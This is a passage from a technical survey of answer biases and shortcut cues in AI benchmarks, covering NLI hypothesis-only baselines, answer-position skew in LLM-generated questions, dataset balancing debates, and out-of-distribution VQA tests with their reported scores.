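| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.2 | 99.9 | 69 | 79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.1 | 99.9 | 73 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8 | 99.9 | 90 | 93 |

Qwen3-4B answers almost every question correctly when the evidence is present, but when the evidence is missing, it almost never answers that it is missing. Its pooled score on eight items is barely better than that of a constant answer. Adding items changed the pooled score by 14 points, although the model's behavior stayed the same.

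Accuracy on ambiguous items also doesn't show which person a model names when it is wrong. Gomes and colleagues therefore report a bias score, which is the error rate multiplied by how far the wrong answers lean towards the stereotype. The reported scores imply that about 88% of GPT-4.1-mini's wrong answers and 86% of Gemini's fit the stereotype, although Gemini makes far fewer errors.

Each item goes to the model three times, with the options rotated, and the majority answer counts. A model that always picks option A therefore gives three different answers, gets no majority and scores zero. The benchmark's two option orders are rotations of each other, so they produce the same three prompts, and the 4,320 items in each language provide about as much evidence as 2,160. Odd wording of the "unknown" option can also partly explain low accuracy on ambiguous items. In a pilot on 150 items with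 one model, Qwen3-4B almost never chose a literal Bangla translation of that option, so Gomes and colleagues switched to "not enough information".

### Answers in predictable places

Benchmark builders increasingly use language models to write multiple-choice questions, and these models put the correct option in some positions more often than others.

In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write 1,000 exam questions each in five subjects, and 480 more about news articles. Five models that accept images wrote 480 questions each about pictures. The Llama models favoured A for the correct answer, and Llama-3.1-8B put it there in 47.9% of the exam questions. The Qwen and DeepSeek models leaned towards B, the Gemini models leaned towards B and C, and almost every model underused D.

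The paper measures the skew by adding up how far each position's share of correct answers is from 25%. Gemini 3 Pro's skew on exam questions is 0.66, so its favoured positions hold 33 percentage points more of the correct answers than they would in an even split. If those positions are B and C, they hold 83% of the correct answers, and always picking the more common one scores over 41%. Larger models did not reliably spread the answers more evenly than small ones. For most models, the skew was at least as strong in the questions about news articles, even though the models had a text to work from.

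When the models wrote four answers without option letters, nine of the ten put the correct answer first more often than they had with letters. DeepSeek-Reasoner's share of correct answers in first place rose from 28.5% to 55.2%. A builder who collects answers as an unlabelled list and adds the letters afterwards would inherit this skew.

Tang and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt asking for roughly equal numbers of each correct letter. Every model spread its correct answers more evenly as a result. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro came close to perfect balance on the news and picture questions, but the smaller models' answers were still uneven. Shuffling the options with a program after the model writes them works better for any model, and can give each position exactly a quarter of the answers. Shuffling doesn't change what the options contain, so the longest option may still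 be the correct one too often.

Position can also reveal the answer when the question is about a long text and has no answer options. Some benchmarks give a model the log of an AI agent's failed attempt at a task and ask which step caused the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) checked 14 sets of logs from five benchmarks for what a guesser can score from the step number alone. The highest score such a guesser could reach was 88% on 34 failed airline tasks and 67% on 39 runs by a larger agent. These scores were high because of how the failures were labelled. Rerunning the tasks confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of the failures in that benchmark. For most of the others, the label marks the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always the last step. Scoring only the failures with a confirmed step lowered the maximum to near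 random. Removing some of the "last step" answers instead would have left unconfirmed labels in the benchmark.

### What a blind test proves

Researchers have debated blind tests most carefully in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. A blind model gets only the hypothesis. It should do no better than always giving the most common label, since nobody can tell whether "A boy is crying" follows from a sentence they haven't read.

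*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) trained classifiers on only the hypotheses from ten datasets, and on six they clearly beat always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, the best known of the ten, the margin was 35 points. Paid workers had written SNLI's hypotheses, one for each label, and they tended to use particular words for contradictions. The test is now routine, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still starts by training a hypothesis-only model.

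#### A low blind score doesn't clear a benchmark

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built trivial datasets that pass a blind test. In one, they copied each SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with that label. A blind model gets only the hypothesis, which appears once with each label, so it can't beat chance. A model that also gets the premise can read the answer from it.

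Testing the premise alone would catch that trick, so they made a second version. They added one of three code words to each premise and one of another three to each hypothesis. Each label has three of the nine possible pairs, chosen so that every word appears equally often with every label. Neither half of the input then gives any clue to the label, but the two words together determine it.

A template generator can produce the same thing by accident. Suppose the question is "Does Mary have the [object]?" For a "yes" answer, the generator picks an object Mary has taken. For a "no" answer, it picks an object that isn't in the story, because that is the easiest way to be sure of the answer.

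| Object in the story | Object in the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Apple | Yes |
| Apple | Football | No |
| Football | Apple | No |
| Football | Football | Yes |

Each question and each story has one "yes" answer and one "no" answer, so a model that sees only the question or only the story scores 50%. But a program that only checks whether the object's name occurs in the story scores 100%, without working out who has what. The benchmark would still pass any balance check that counts answers by template and slot value. Asking the "no" questions about objects that another person in the story is holding removes the shortcut.

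Feng and colleagues also looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. A classifier built on the language model BERT scored 88.28% with both sentences and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. Adding the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised the score to 74.6%, closing 15% of the gap between 70.10% and 100%. In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". The model predicts "contradiction", apparently because children near cameras in the training data are usually smiling. Some of the gain could be fair inference, since the noun carries a little information about the scene, but Feng and colleagues call the pattern an artefact because the word looks useless to a person.

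When a blind test finds no shortcut, it rules out only the shortcuts it could have found. It can miss those that combine two parts of the input, and nobody can list them all. Feng and colleagues give the example of SWAG, a multiple-choice benchmark whose builders chose wrong options that fooled a set of classifiers that saw only part of the input. BERT, given the full input, soon solved it easily. AFLite can find combined patterns because its classifiers see the whole example, but it also removes easy questions.

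#### A high blind score doesn't convict a model

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model that could guess the label from the hypothesis alone actually ignores the premise. The language model RoBERTa scored 91% when trained on SNLI with the premises and 70% when trained without them. They then took test examples that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, since in these the hypothesis was most likely to give away the label. They rewrote each premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis unchanged.

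In one example, the premise is that a little girl is walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert contradicts it. In the edited premise, the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, so the same hypothesis follows. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would still answer "contradiction".

They made 300 such edits to SNLI, 50 for each change of label. Given both sentences, RoBERTa got 73% of them right on average, and the word-counting model got 16%. RoBERTa had therefore learned to use the premise, even though its training data would have let it score 70% without it. It got about 75% right on 300 more edits to a related task.

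The result is less reassuring than the paper's title suggests. When the label changed from "neutral" to "entailment", RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time, which seems to conflict with the paper's remark that it consistently scored above 70%. Its overall accuracy was 73%, 18 points below its ordinary test score. Hand-edited sentences may be harder, but some of the drop probably comes from the giveaways in the hypotheses. Srikanth and Rudinger treat a high blind score as a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, not as proof that it does.

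A separate test can show whether a model follows a particular giveaway. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses the same kind of agent logs and edits them so that the giveaway moves while the real error stays where it was. The right answer doesn't change, so any change in the model's answer comes from the giveaway.

Srikanth and Rudinger edited by hand and wondered whether a program could do it. A program can do this for a template benchmark, because the generator computes the answers. The generator can change one event in a bAbI-style story, so that Mary drops the football in the kitchen instead of the garden, then ask the same question and store the new answer. The two stories form a pair like those in VQA v2 or NaturalBench, and the builder can score them together.

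## Deciding how far to balance, and scoring models on what remains

Counting answers in finer groups finds more cues but means losing more questions, so a builder has to stop somewhere, and researchers disagree about where. Some want no word in a question to hint at its answer, while others think many of these hints reflect knowledge a model ought to have.

### Testing whether one word predicts the answer

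Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strict view. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single feature of the text should carry any information about the answer. If a question has k possible answers and x is a feature, such as the presence of a word, their condition is

P(answer | x) = 1/k

for every answer and every x. Film reviews containing the word "amazing" are mostly positive, but a competent reader knows that the word can also be sarcastic or follow a "not". A test of understanding should therefore have "amazing" in as many negative reviews as positive ones. They accept that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately.

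In a template benchmark, the obvious features to check are the slot words. Gardner and colleagues use a standard test to separate real skew from luck. If n questions contain the word and a share p of them have a given answer, then

z = (p − 1/k) / √((1/k)(1 − 1/k)/n)

and a large z is unlikely to be luck. Suppose the yes/no template "Did you hear a [sound]?" can name 20 sounds. "Thunder" fills the slot in 400 questions, and 228 of them (57%) have the answer "yes". Then z = 0.07/0.025 = 2.8.

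For a single word, a z above 2.33 has less than a 1% chance of being luck, so thunder looks skewed. But the builder is testing 20 words, and 20 fair words would produce at least one such result about 18% of the time. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 1% by the number of tests. The limit for z then rises to 3.29, and thunder passes. Turning the formula round gives the largest share of "yes" that passes:

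1/2 + 3.29 / (2√n)

| Questions containing the word | Largest share of "yes" that passes |
|---|---|
| 100 | 66% |
| 400 | 58% |
| 2,000 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 52% |

The test accounts for small group sizes, where a plain mode score exaggerates the skew, but it can miss large skews in those groups. For example, a DAQA template with one slot has about 1,850 test questions spread over 20 sounds, or roughly 92 per sound. The answer for a sound could be "yes" 67% of the time and still pass. With 10,000 questions per word, the test flags skews that would gain a guesser only two points. A builder therefore needs the mode score as well, to see whether a real skew is large enough to matter.

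Gardner and colleagues also show why making more questions doesn't help. Suppose the questions that contain a certain word are half "yes" and half "no", and someone who writes or selects questions throws out a share r of the "no" ones. "Yes" then makes up 1/(2 − r) of the rest, however many questions there are. Throwing out a quarter of the "no" questions gives 57% "yes".

Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI's sentence pairs, correcting for the number of words tested, about 28,000. It flagged far more words than earlier methods, which had looked only for words strongly skewed towards one label. The flagged words included common ones such as "for", "to", "there" and "near". Models appear to learn these small skews. When a model trained on SNLI saw only a single word, it gave the "entailment" label an average of 14.7 percentage points more probability for the words most skewed towards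 that label than for the least skewed ones. Single words are unusual inputs, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

Their analysis finds that, under strong simplifying assumptions, editing questions to change the answers removes the skew only if the edits change the answer about half the time. Edits to a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs came close to this, changing the answer 43% of the time for the median word, and almost every word then passed the test. Edits to a set of film reviews changed the label every time, and the skews were no smaller than before.

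### Balancing too little and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words doesn't remove all the shortcuts, and that balancing the data completely would also remove everything a model should learn from it. They illustrate this with a training set of four phrases.

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
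| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word appears once with each sentiment, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can still get all four examples right by memorising them, without learning what "not" does. If it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will get "not very good" wrong.

Balancing pairs of words would close this loophole, but "very good" would then have to be negative as often as positive, and a model could learn nothing from such phrases. Likewise, if the longest text has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words makes every answer equally likely for each complete text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes all the shortcuts and keeps the meaning.

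A template benchmark can be balanced further than this argument suggests, because its answers depend on an input as well as a question. A builder can balance every combination of slot values so that the question reveals nothing about the answer, while the picture or recording still determines it. Pair scoring has the same effect. The argument applies only when the balancing also covers the complete input, and in practice the builder will run out of questions before reaching that point.

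Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some hints should stay. People leave most of what they mean unsaid, so a reader needs defaults, such as that an elephant is taller than a zebra or that people are happy to receive a gift. A model that learned from perfectly balanced data would have no such defaults. Schwartz and Stanovsky do, however, want models to unlearn social stereotypes.

This argument applies to training data. Balancing a test can't change what a model knows about elephants unless developers train on questions from the same generator, as some have done for VSI-Bench. A builder can therefore accept the argument and still balance the test strictly.

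Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that filtering can win in the long run. WinoGrande's builders filtered it with AFLite, and the best score still rose from 79% to 90% within about two years. They suggest three alternatives:

- Training data with more varied contexts, including negation, sarcasm and metaphor.
- Models that can decline to answer or ask for more information.
- Little or no training on each task, with the effort going into large test sets instead.

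Barring models from training on a generator's questions suits template benchmarks well, since it keeps them from learning how often each answer occurs. But the builder can't enforce the ban once the templates are public.

### Guessing and declining to answer

Hudson and Manning defend guessing more directly. They call an educated guess "a legitimate choice" when a model has no other information, and say people make such guesses too. This is partly why they smoothed the distribution of GQA's answers without making it uniform. If a bowl hides most of an apple, "red" is a sensible answer. But a benchmark gives the same credit to a model that guesses "red" and one that sees the apple, so readers can't tell from the score how often each happened.

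Letting models decline to answer would separate the two, but tests of this ability have priors too. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) checked whether a simple classifier could pick out the unanswerable questions in earlier benchmarks from the text or the image alone. It measured the chance that the classifier ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so 50% is guessing. On two parts of a benchmark called MM-UPD, the classifier reached 100% and 99.8% from the text, because the builders had made questions unanswerable by removing options or using stock wording. On one part of another benchmark, TUBench, it reached 100% from the image, because masking had left visible traces. On the paper's own benchmark of 300 questions, it scored 48% from the question and 47% from the image.

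A skewed training set also makes a model's confidence a worse guide to when it should decline to answer. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) trained models on the biased set from Liu and colleagues' version of MUSIC-AVQA and tested them on both the biased and balanced questions. For an older model, ST-AVQA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 7.35 points on the biased test and 10.76 on the balanced one.

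### Giving the test different answers from the training set

A builder who leaves a prior in the benchmark can still stop models from benefiting from it. VQA-CP ("changing priors") does this by giving the training and test questions different common answers. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) built it in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* from VQA v1 and from VQA v2, which gives most questions a second image.

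VQA-CP pools the training and validation questions from VQA and groups those with the same opening words and the same answer. For example, all the questions that begin "What color is the" and have the answer "white" form one group. Each whole group is then assigned to either training or test, until the test set has about a third of the questions. In the version built from VQA v1, the most common sport is tennis in training and skiing in the test. The groups are chosen so that nearly all the words in the test questions also appear in training, so a model has seen the concept of skiing but can't score well by guessing tennis.

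The table compares scores on ordinary VQA v2 with scores on VQA-CP v2, for models trained on the matching training set.

| Model | VQA v2, all | VQA-CP v2, all | VQA v2, yes/no | VQA-CP v2, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the opening words | 32.06 | 8.76 | 64.42 | 19.36 |
| Blind LSTM | 43.01 | 15.95 | 67.95 | 35.09 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 | 68.89 | 38.35 |
| NMN | 51.62 | 27.47 | 73.38 | 38.94 |
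| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 77.91 | 41.01 |

The four trained models lost between 23 and 27 points. On yes/no questions they all scored below 50%, which is worse than random guessing. SAN scored just above NMN on VQA v2 but below it on VQA-CP.

The size of the drop in score is harder to interpret. A model that ignores images will lose points, but so will one that relies on the image and falls back on the common answer only when the image is unclear. Hudson and Manning object that VQA-CP penalises models, perhaps unfairly, for learning real properties of their training data. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey, still treats the drop as a direct measure of shortcut learning, which is too simple.

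### Scoring well by reversing the prior

VQA-CP also has a weakness, because its test answers are as skewed as its training answers, but in the opposite direction. A guesser who knows this can choose answers that were rare in training. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) shows that this strategy works well.

Their simplest method never uses the image. It counts how often each answer goes with each opening phrase in training, then draws answers at random with probabilities inversely proportional to those counts. If 90% of the training answers to "Is the" questions are "yes" and 10% are "no", it answers "no" 90% of the time. If 90% of the test answers are "no", it scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

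Another method runs an ordinary model and rules out its top-scoring answer. A third trains the model on extra copies of the questions paired with random images, and lowers the score of the correct answer on those copies. Teney and colleagues also held back 8,000 training questions to test how each method does when the answer prior is the same as in training.

| Method | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, numbers | Test, other answers | Held-back training questions |
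|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model (BUTD) | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 64.73 |
| Random answers, reversed counts | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 24.35 |
| Ordinary model, favourite answer struck out | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 30.90 |
| Training with random images | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 54.24 |
| Best published method in the comparison | 52.01 | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 | not reported |

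Random answers beat every published method on yes/no and number questions. Training with random images gave the best overall score, but almost all of the gain came from those two question types, and the method lost ten points on the held-back questions.

Researchers had missed this for two reasons, according to Teney and colleagues. VQA-CP has no validation set, so most teams chose their settings by checking scores on the test set, which favors methods that reverse the prior. They also measured performance on ordinary questions by training a second copy of the model on VQA v2, where answers are more evenly distributed and a method that steers a model away from common answers does little damage. When Teney and colleagues tested training with random images this way, it lowered the score by only 2.7 points.

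They recommend testing one trained model on both kinds of question, using the 8,000 held-back questions for the ordinary kind. They suggest judging methods mainly on the "other" questions, which have too many possible answers for a reversed guess to work. For new benchmarks, they recommend several test sets with different kinds and degrees of shift, so that a method can't succeed by adapting to just one.

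Researchers still try to score well on VQA-CP. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a record of 71.33% on it, but we can't tell from that number alone how much of the gain came from the yes/no questions.

### Scoring the rare answers separately

GQA-OOD leaves the training set alone and changes only how the test is scored. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, start from the balanced version of GQA and its local groups, such as questions about the colour of roses. They keep the groups whose answers are still uneven, meaning that the normalised entropy is below 0.9. Within each group, an answer is rare if

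number of questions with that answer ≤ 1.2 × average number of questions per answer

and frequent otherwise. Suppose a group has 100 questions about roses, with 60 red, 25 white, 10 pink and 5 blue. The average is 25 questions per answer, so the cut-off is 30. Red is frequent, and the other three are rare. A guesser who always answers "red" scores 60% on the whole group, 100% on the frequent answer and zero on the rare ones.

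The test has 2,796 questions, 1,063 of them with rare answers. The models in the table date from 2020 or earlier.

| Model | Uses the image | All | Frequent answers | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the type of question | No | 21.6 | 24.1 | 17.8 |
| Blind LSTM | No | 30.7 | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| BUTD | Yes | 46.4 | 49.1 | 42.1 |
| BAN4 | Yes | 50.2 | 51.9 | 47.2 |
| MCAN | Yes | 50.8 | 53.4 | 46.5 |
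| MMN | Yes | 52.7 | 55.5 | 48.0 |
| LXMERT | Yes | 54.6 | 57.7 | 49.8 |

Every model does worse on the rare answers, and the blind LSTM has the largest relative drop. It still gets 24% of them right, probably because an answer that is rare for one object can be common for the type of question, as white is for roses and colour questions. A score on rare answers therefore needs its own blind baseline. With 1,063 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 1.8-point gap between MMN and LXMERT could easily be luck.

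The clearest case of an average hiding a difference is BUTD, which scored 60.7% overall when trained on GQA's balanced questions and 59.8% when trained on the raw, skewed pool. On rare answers, using the strictest of the three cut-offs that Kervadec and colleagues tried, the two versions scored 24.6% and 18.3% respectively.

As the cut-off became stricter, every ordinary model's accuracy fell, ending about 30 points below its overall score. But the accuracy of a model that received the correct list of objects instead of the image barely changed with the rarity of the answer. This suggests that the ordinary models were guessing because they couldn't recognise the objects well enough.

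The comparison with VQA-CP supports Teney and colleagues' criticism. LM, a method for reducing bias, raised BUTD's score on VQA-CP from 40.1% to 52.0%. On GQA-OOD it lowered the score on rare answers from 42.1% to 32.2%, and also lowered the score on frequent answers. Keeping frequent answers in the test exposes a method that simply avoids predicting them.

### Shortcuts beyond the question type

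Both VQA-CP and GQA-OOD group questions by their wording, but a model can also pick up cues from the image. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced VQA-VS, a dataset built from VQA v2 to test nine kinds of cue. Some are in the question, such as its opening words, a keyword or a pair of keywords. Others are objects in the image, alone or combined with words. For example, if the image contains a racket, "tennis" is a safe guess for "What sport is this?"

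To find the keyword for a question, they take the word that is most strongly associated with its answer, measured by

log [ f(word, answer) × K / (f(word) × f(answer)) ]

where f counts the questions in which something occurs and K is the total number of questions. They do the same for objects. Then, for each kind of cue, they group the test questions by it and keep the rare answers, using Kervadec and colleagues' cut-offs. This gives nine tests of rare answers, alongside an ordinary test with the same answer prior as the training set.

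| Model | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-VS, ordinary test | VQA-VS, rare by opening words | VQA-VS, average of nine rare tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 41.57 | 65.20 | 32.43 | 46.80 |
| UpDn with LMH | 52.01 | 56.89 | 33.36 | 45.85 |
| UpDn with SSL | 57.59 | 64.81 | 31.41 | 45.62 |
| LXMERT | 47.19 | 72.21 | 36.46 | 53.70 |

LMH and SSL, two methods for reducing bias, score very well on VQA-CP, but neither improved UpDn on average across the nine tests. LXMERT, which has no special bias-reduction method but was trained on far more images and text, was the best of the eight systems on all nine.

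The choice of validation questions accounts for much of SSL's apparent success. SSL beat UpDn by 0.24 points when Si and colleagues picked the best version of each model using the rare-answer tests, but fell 1.18 points behind when they used ordinary validation questions. They argue that benchmark builders shouldn't publish a validation set of rare answers, because nobody knows in advance how real data will differ. GQA-OOD does include one, which is at least better than tuning on the test.

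The nine tests overlap, so their scores are not independent evidence. About 79% of the questions in the opening-words test are also in the single-object test. The differences between scores also don't measure how much a model relies on each cue. LXMERT scored 36% on the opening-words test and 67% on the test that combines all three cues, but the two contain different questions, and some are harder.

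Builders who use templates can count how often each answer occurs with particular content in the input. The generator already has the annotations, so it can check whether the answer to "What is the person holding?" is nearly always "racket" in images with a tennis court. A blind test can't find this cue because it hides the image from the model.

### Recent models on these tests

Results for newer models show that the choice of test matters. *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) tested PaliGemma-3B, a small Google model that accepts images. Before any training on the benchmark, the model scored 54.42% on VQA v2 and 54.29% on VQA-CP. This near-tie is not evidence of robustness, because the answers in VQA-CP's test are unusual only in comparison with its own training set, which the study didn't use. After training on VQA v2, the model scored 86.29% on VQA v2 and 86.21%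 on VQA-CP, but it had probably trained on many of the VQA-CP test questions, because that test draws on VQA v2's training questions.

They also used VQA-CE, a set of VQA v2 questions chosen as counterexamples to common shortcuts. Training raised the model's score from 30.68% to 71.73% on VQA-CE and from 54.42% to 86.29% on the whole validation set, so the trained model was still about 15 points worse where the shortcuts fail. A builder who wants to test pretrained models should therefore choose rare answers or counterexamples instead of reversing a training set that the models were not trained on.

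*OODBench* (2026) is broader, testing models on examples unlike typical training data, whether or not the answer is rare. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 86.72% on ordinary examples and 58.92% on the hard unusual ones. The other reported measures imply that half of the correct answers are "yes", so GPT-4o scored only about nine points above chance on the hard set.

*Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5* (2026) describes an audio research challenge whose organisers removed questions that a text-only model could solve. Three rounds of filtering, followed by a human check, left 3,000 questions. The organisers applied a related filter to the training questions so that those would also depend on the audio. As with MMStar, the remaining questions may still have patterns that training would reveal.

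Large models are expensive to run, so builders often test them on a sample, which reduces precision most for rare answers. For FortisAVQA, the benchmark of reworded questions about musical performances, Ma and colleagues recommend a 1% sample for large models. The sample has 2,123 questions, of which 698 have rare answers. Only 41 of those 698 are counting questions that need both sound and picture. A score of 50% on 41 questions has a standard error of about eight points, which will hide most differences between models. Sampling more questions with rare answers and fewer with frequent ones would cost the same and measure performance on rare answers more precisely.

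### What to publish with a benchmark

Whatever a builder decides about balancing, other researchers can judge the decision only if the benchmark comes with the following information.

- **The question groups.** State whether the balancing counted answers by template, by slot value, by pairs of slot values or by objects in the input, and how many questions the smallest groups have.
- **The answer distribution for each template.** Give the counts in the released files, because merging batches or deleting near-duplicates can undo what the generator did. Give the number of valid options for each question too, since chance-corrected retention depends on it.
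- **Blind scores with and without training.** Report a pretrained model without the input, and a blind model trained on the generator's own questions or on the other folds of the test, as Brown and colleagues did. Break both down by template, and say how the scoring treats refusals.
- **The number of questions discarded.** Give it for each template and difficulty level, since uneven losses change what the total score measures.
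- **Accuracy on rare answers.** State the cut-off and the number of rare questions, and report frequent answers and a blind score beside it.

The table shows such a record for an invented audio benchmark with two templates.

| | Was there a [sound] immediately after the door slamming? | How many times did you hear a [sound]? |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced by | Template | Template |
| Candidates generated | 8,000 | 2,000 |
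| Questions discarded | 7,200 | 800 |
| Answers in the release | 400 yes, 400 no | 420 zeros, 360 ones, 240 twos, 120 threes, 60 fours |
| Chance | 50% | 20% |
| Per-template mode score | 50% | 35% |
| Blind, untrained | 51% | 22% |
| Blind, trained | 58% | 39% |
| Model with audio | 74% | 66% |
| Frequent answers, blind trained and with audio | none are frequent | 57% and 80% |
| Rare answers, blind trained and with audio | none are rare | 6% and 40% |

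The door-slamming template's answers are exactly balanced, but the trained blind model beats chance by eight points. Some sounds must go with "yes" more often than others, so this builder should count the answers again for each sound. The counting template has the larger gap, 27 points against 16. Even so, the model is right 80% of the time when the count is zero or one, and 40% of the time when it is higher.
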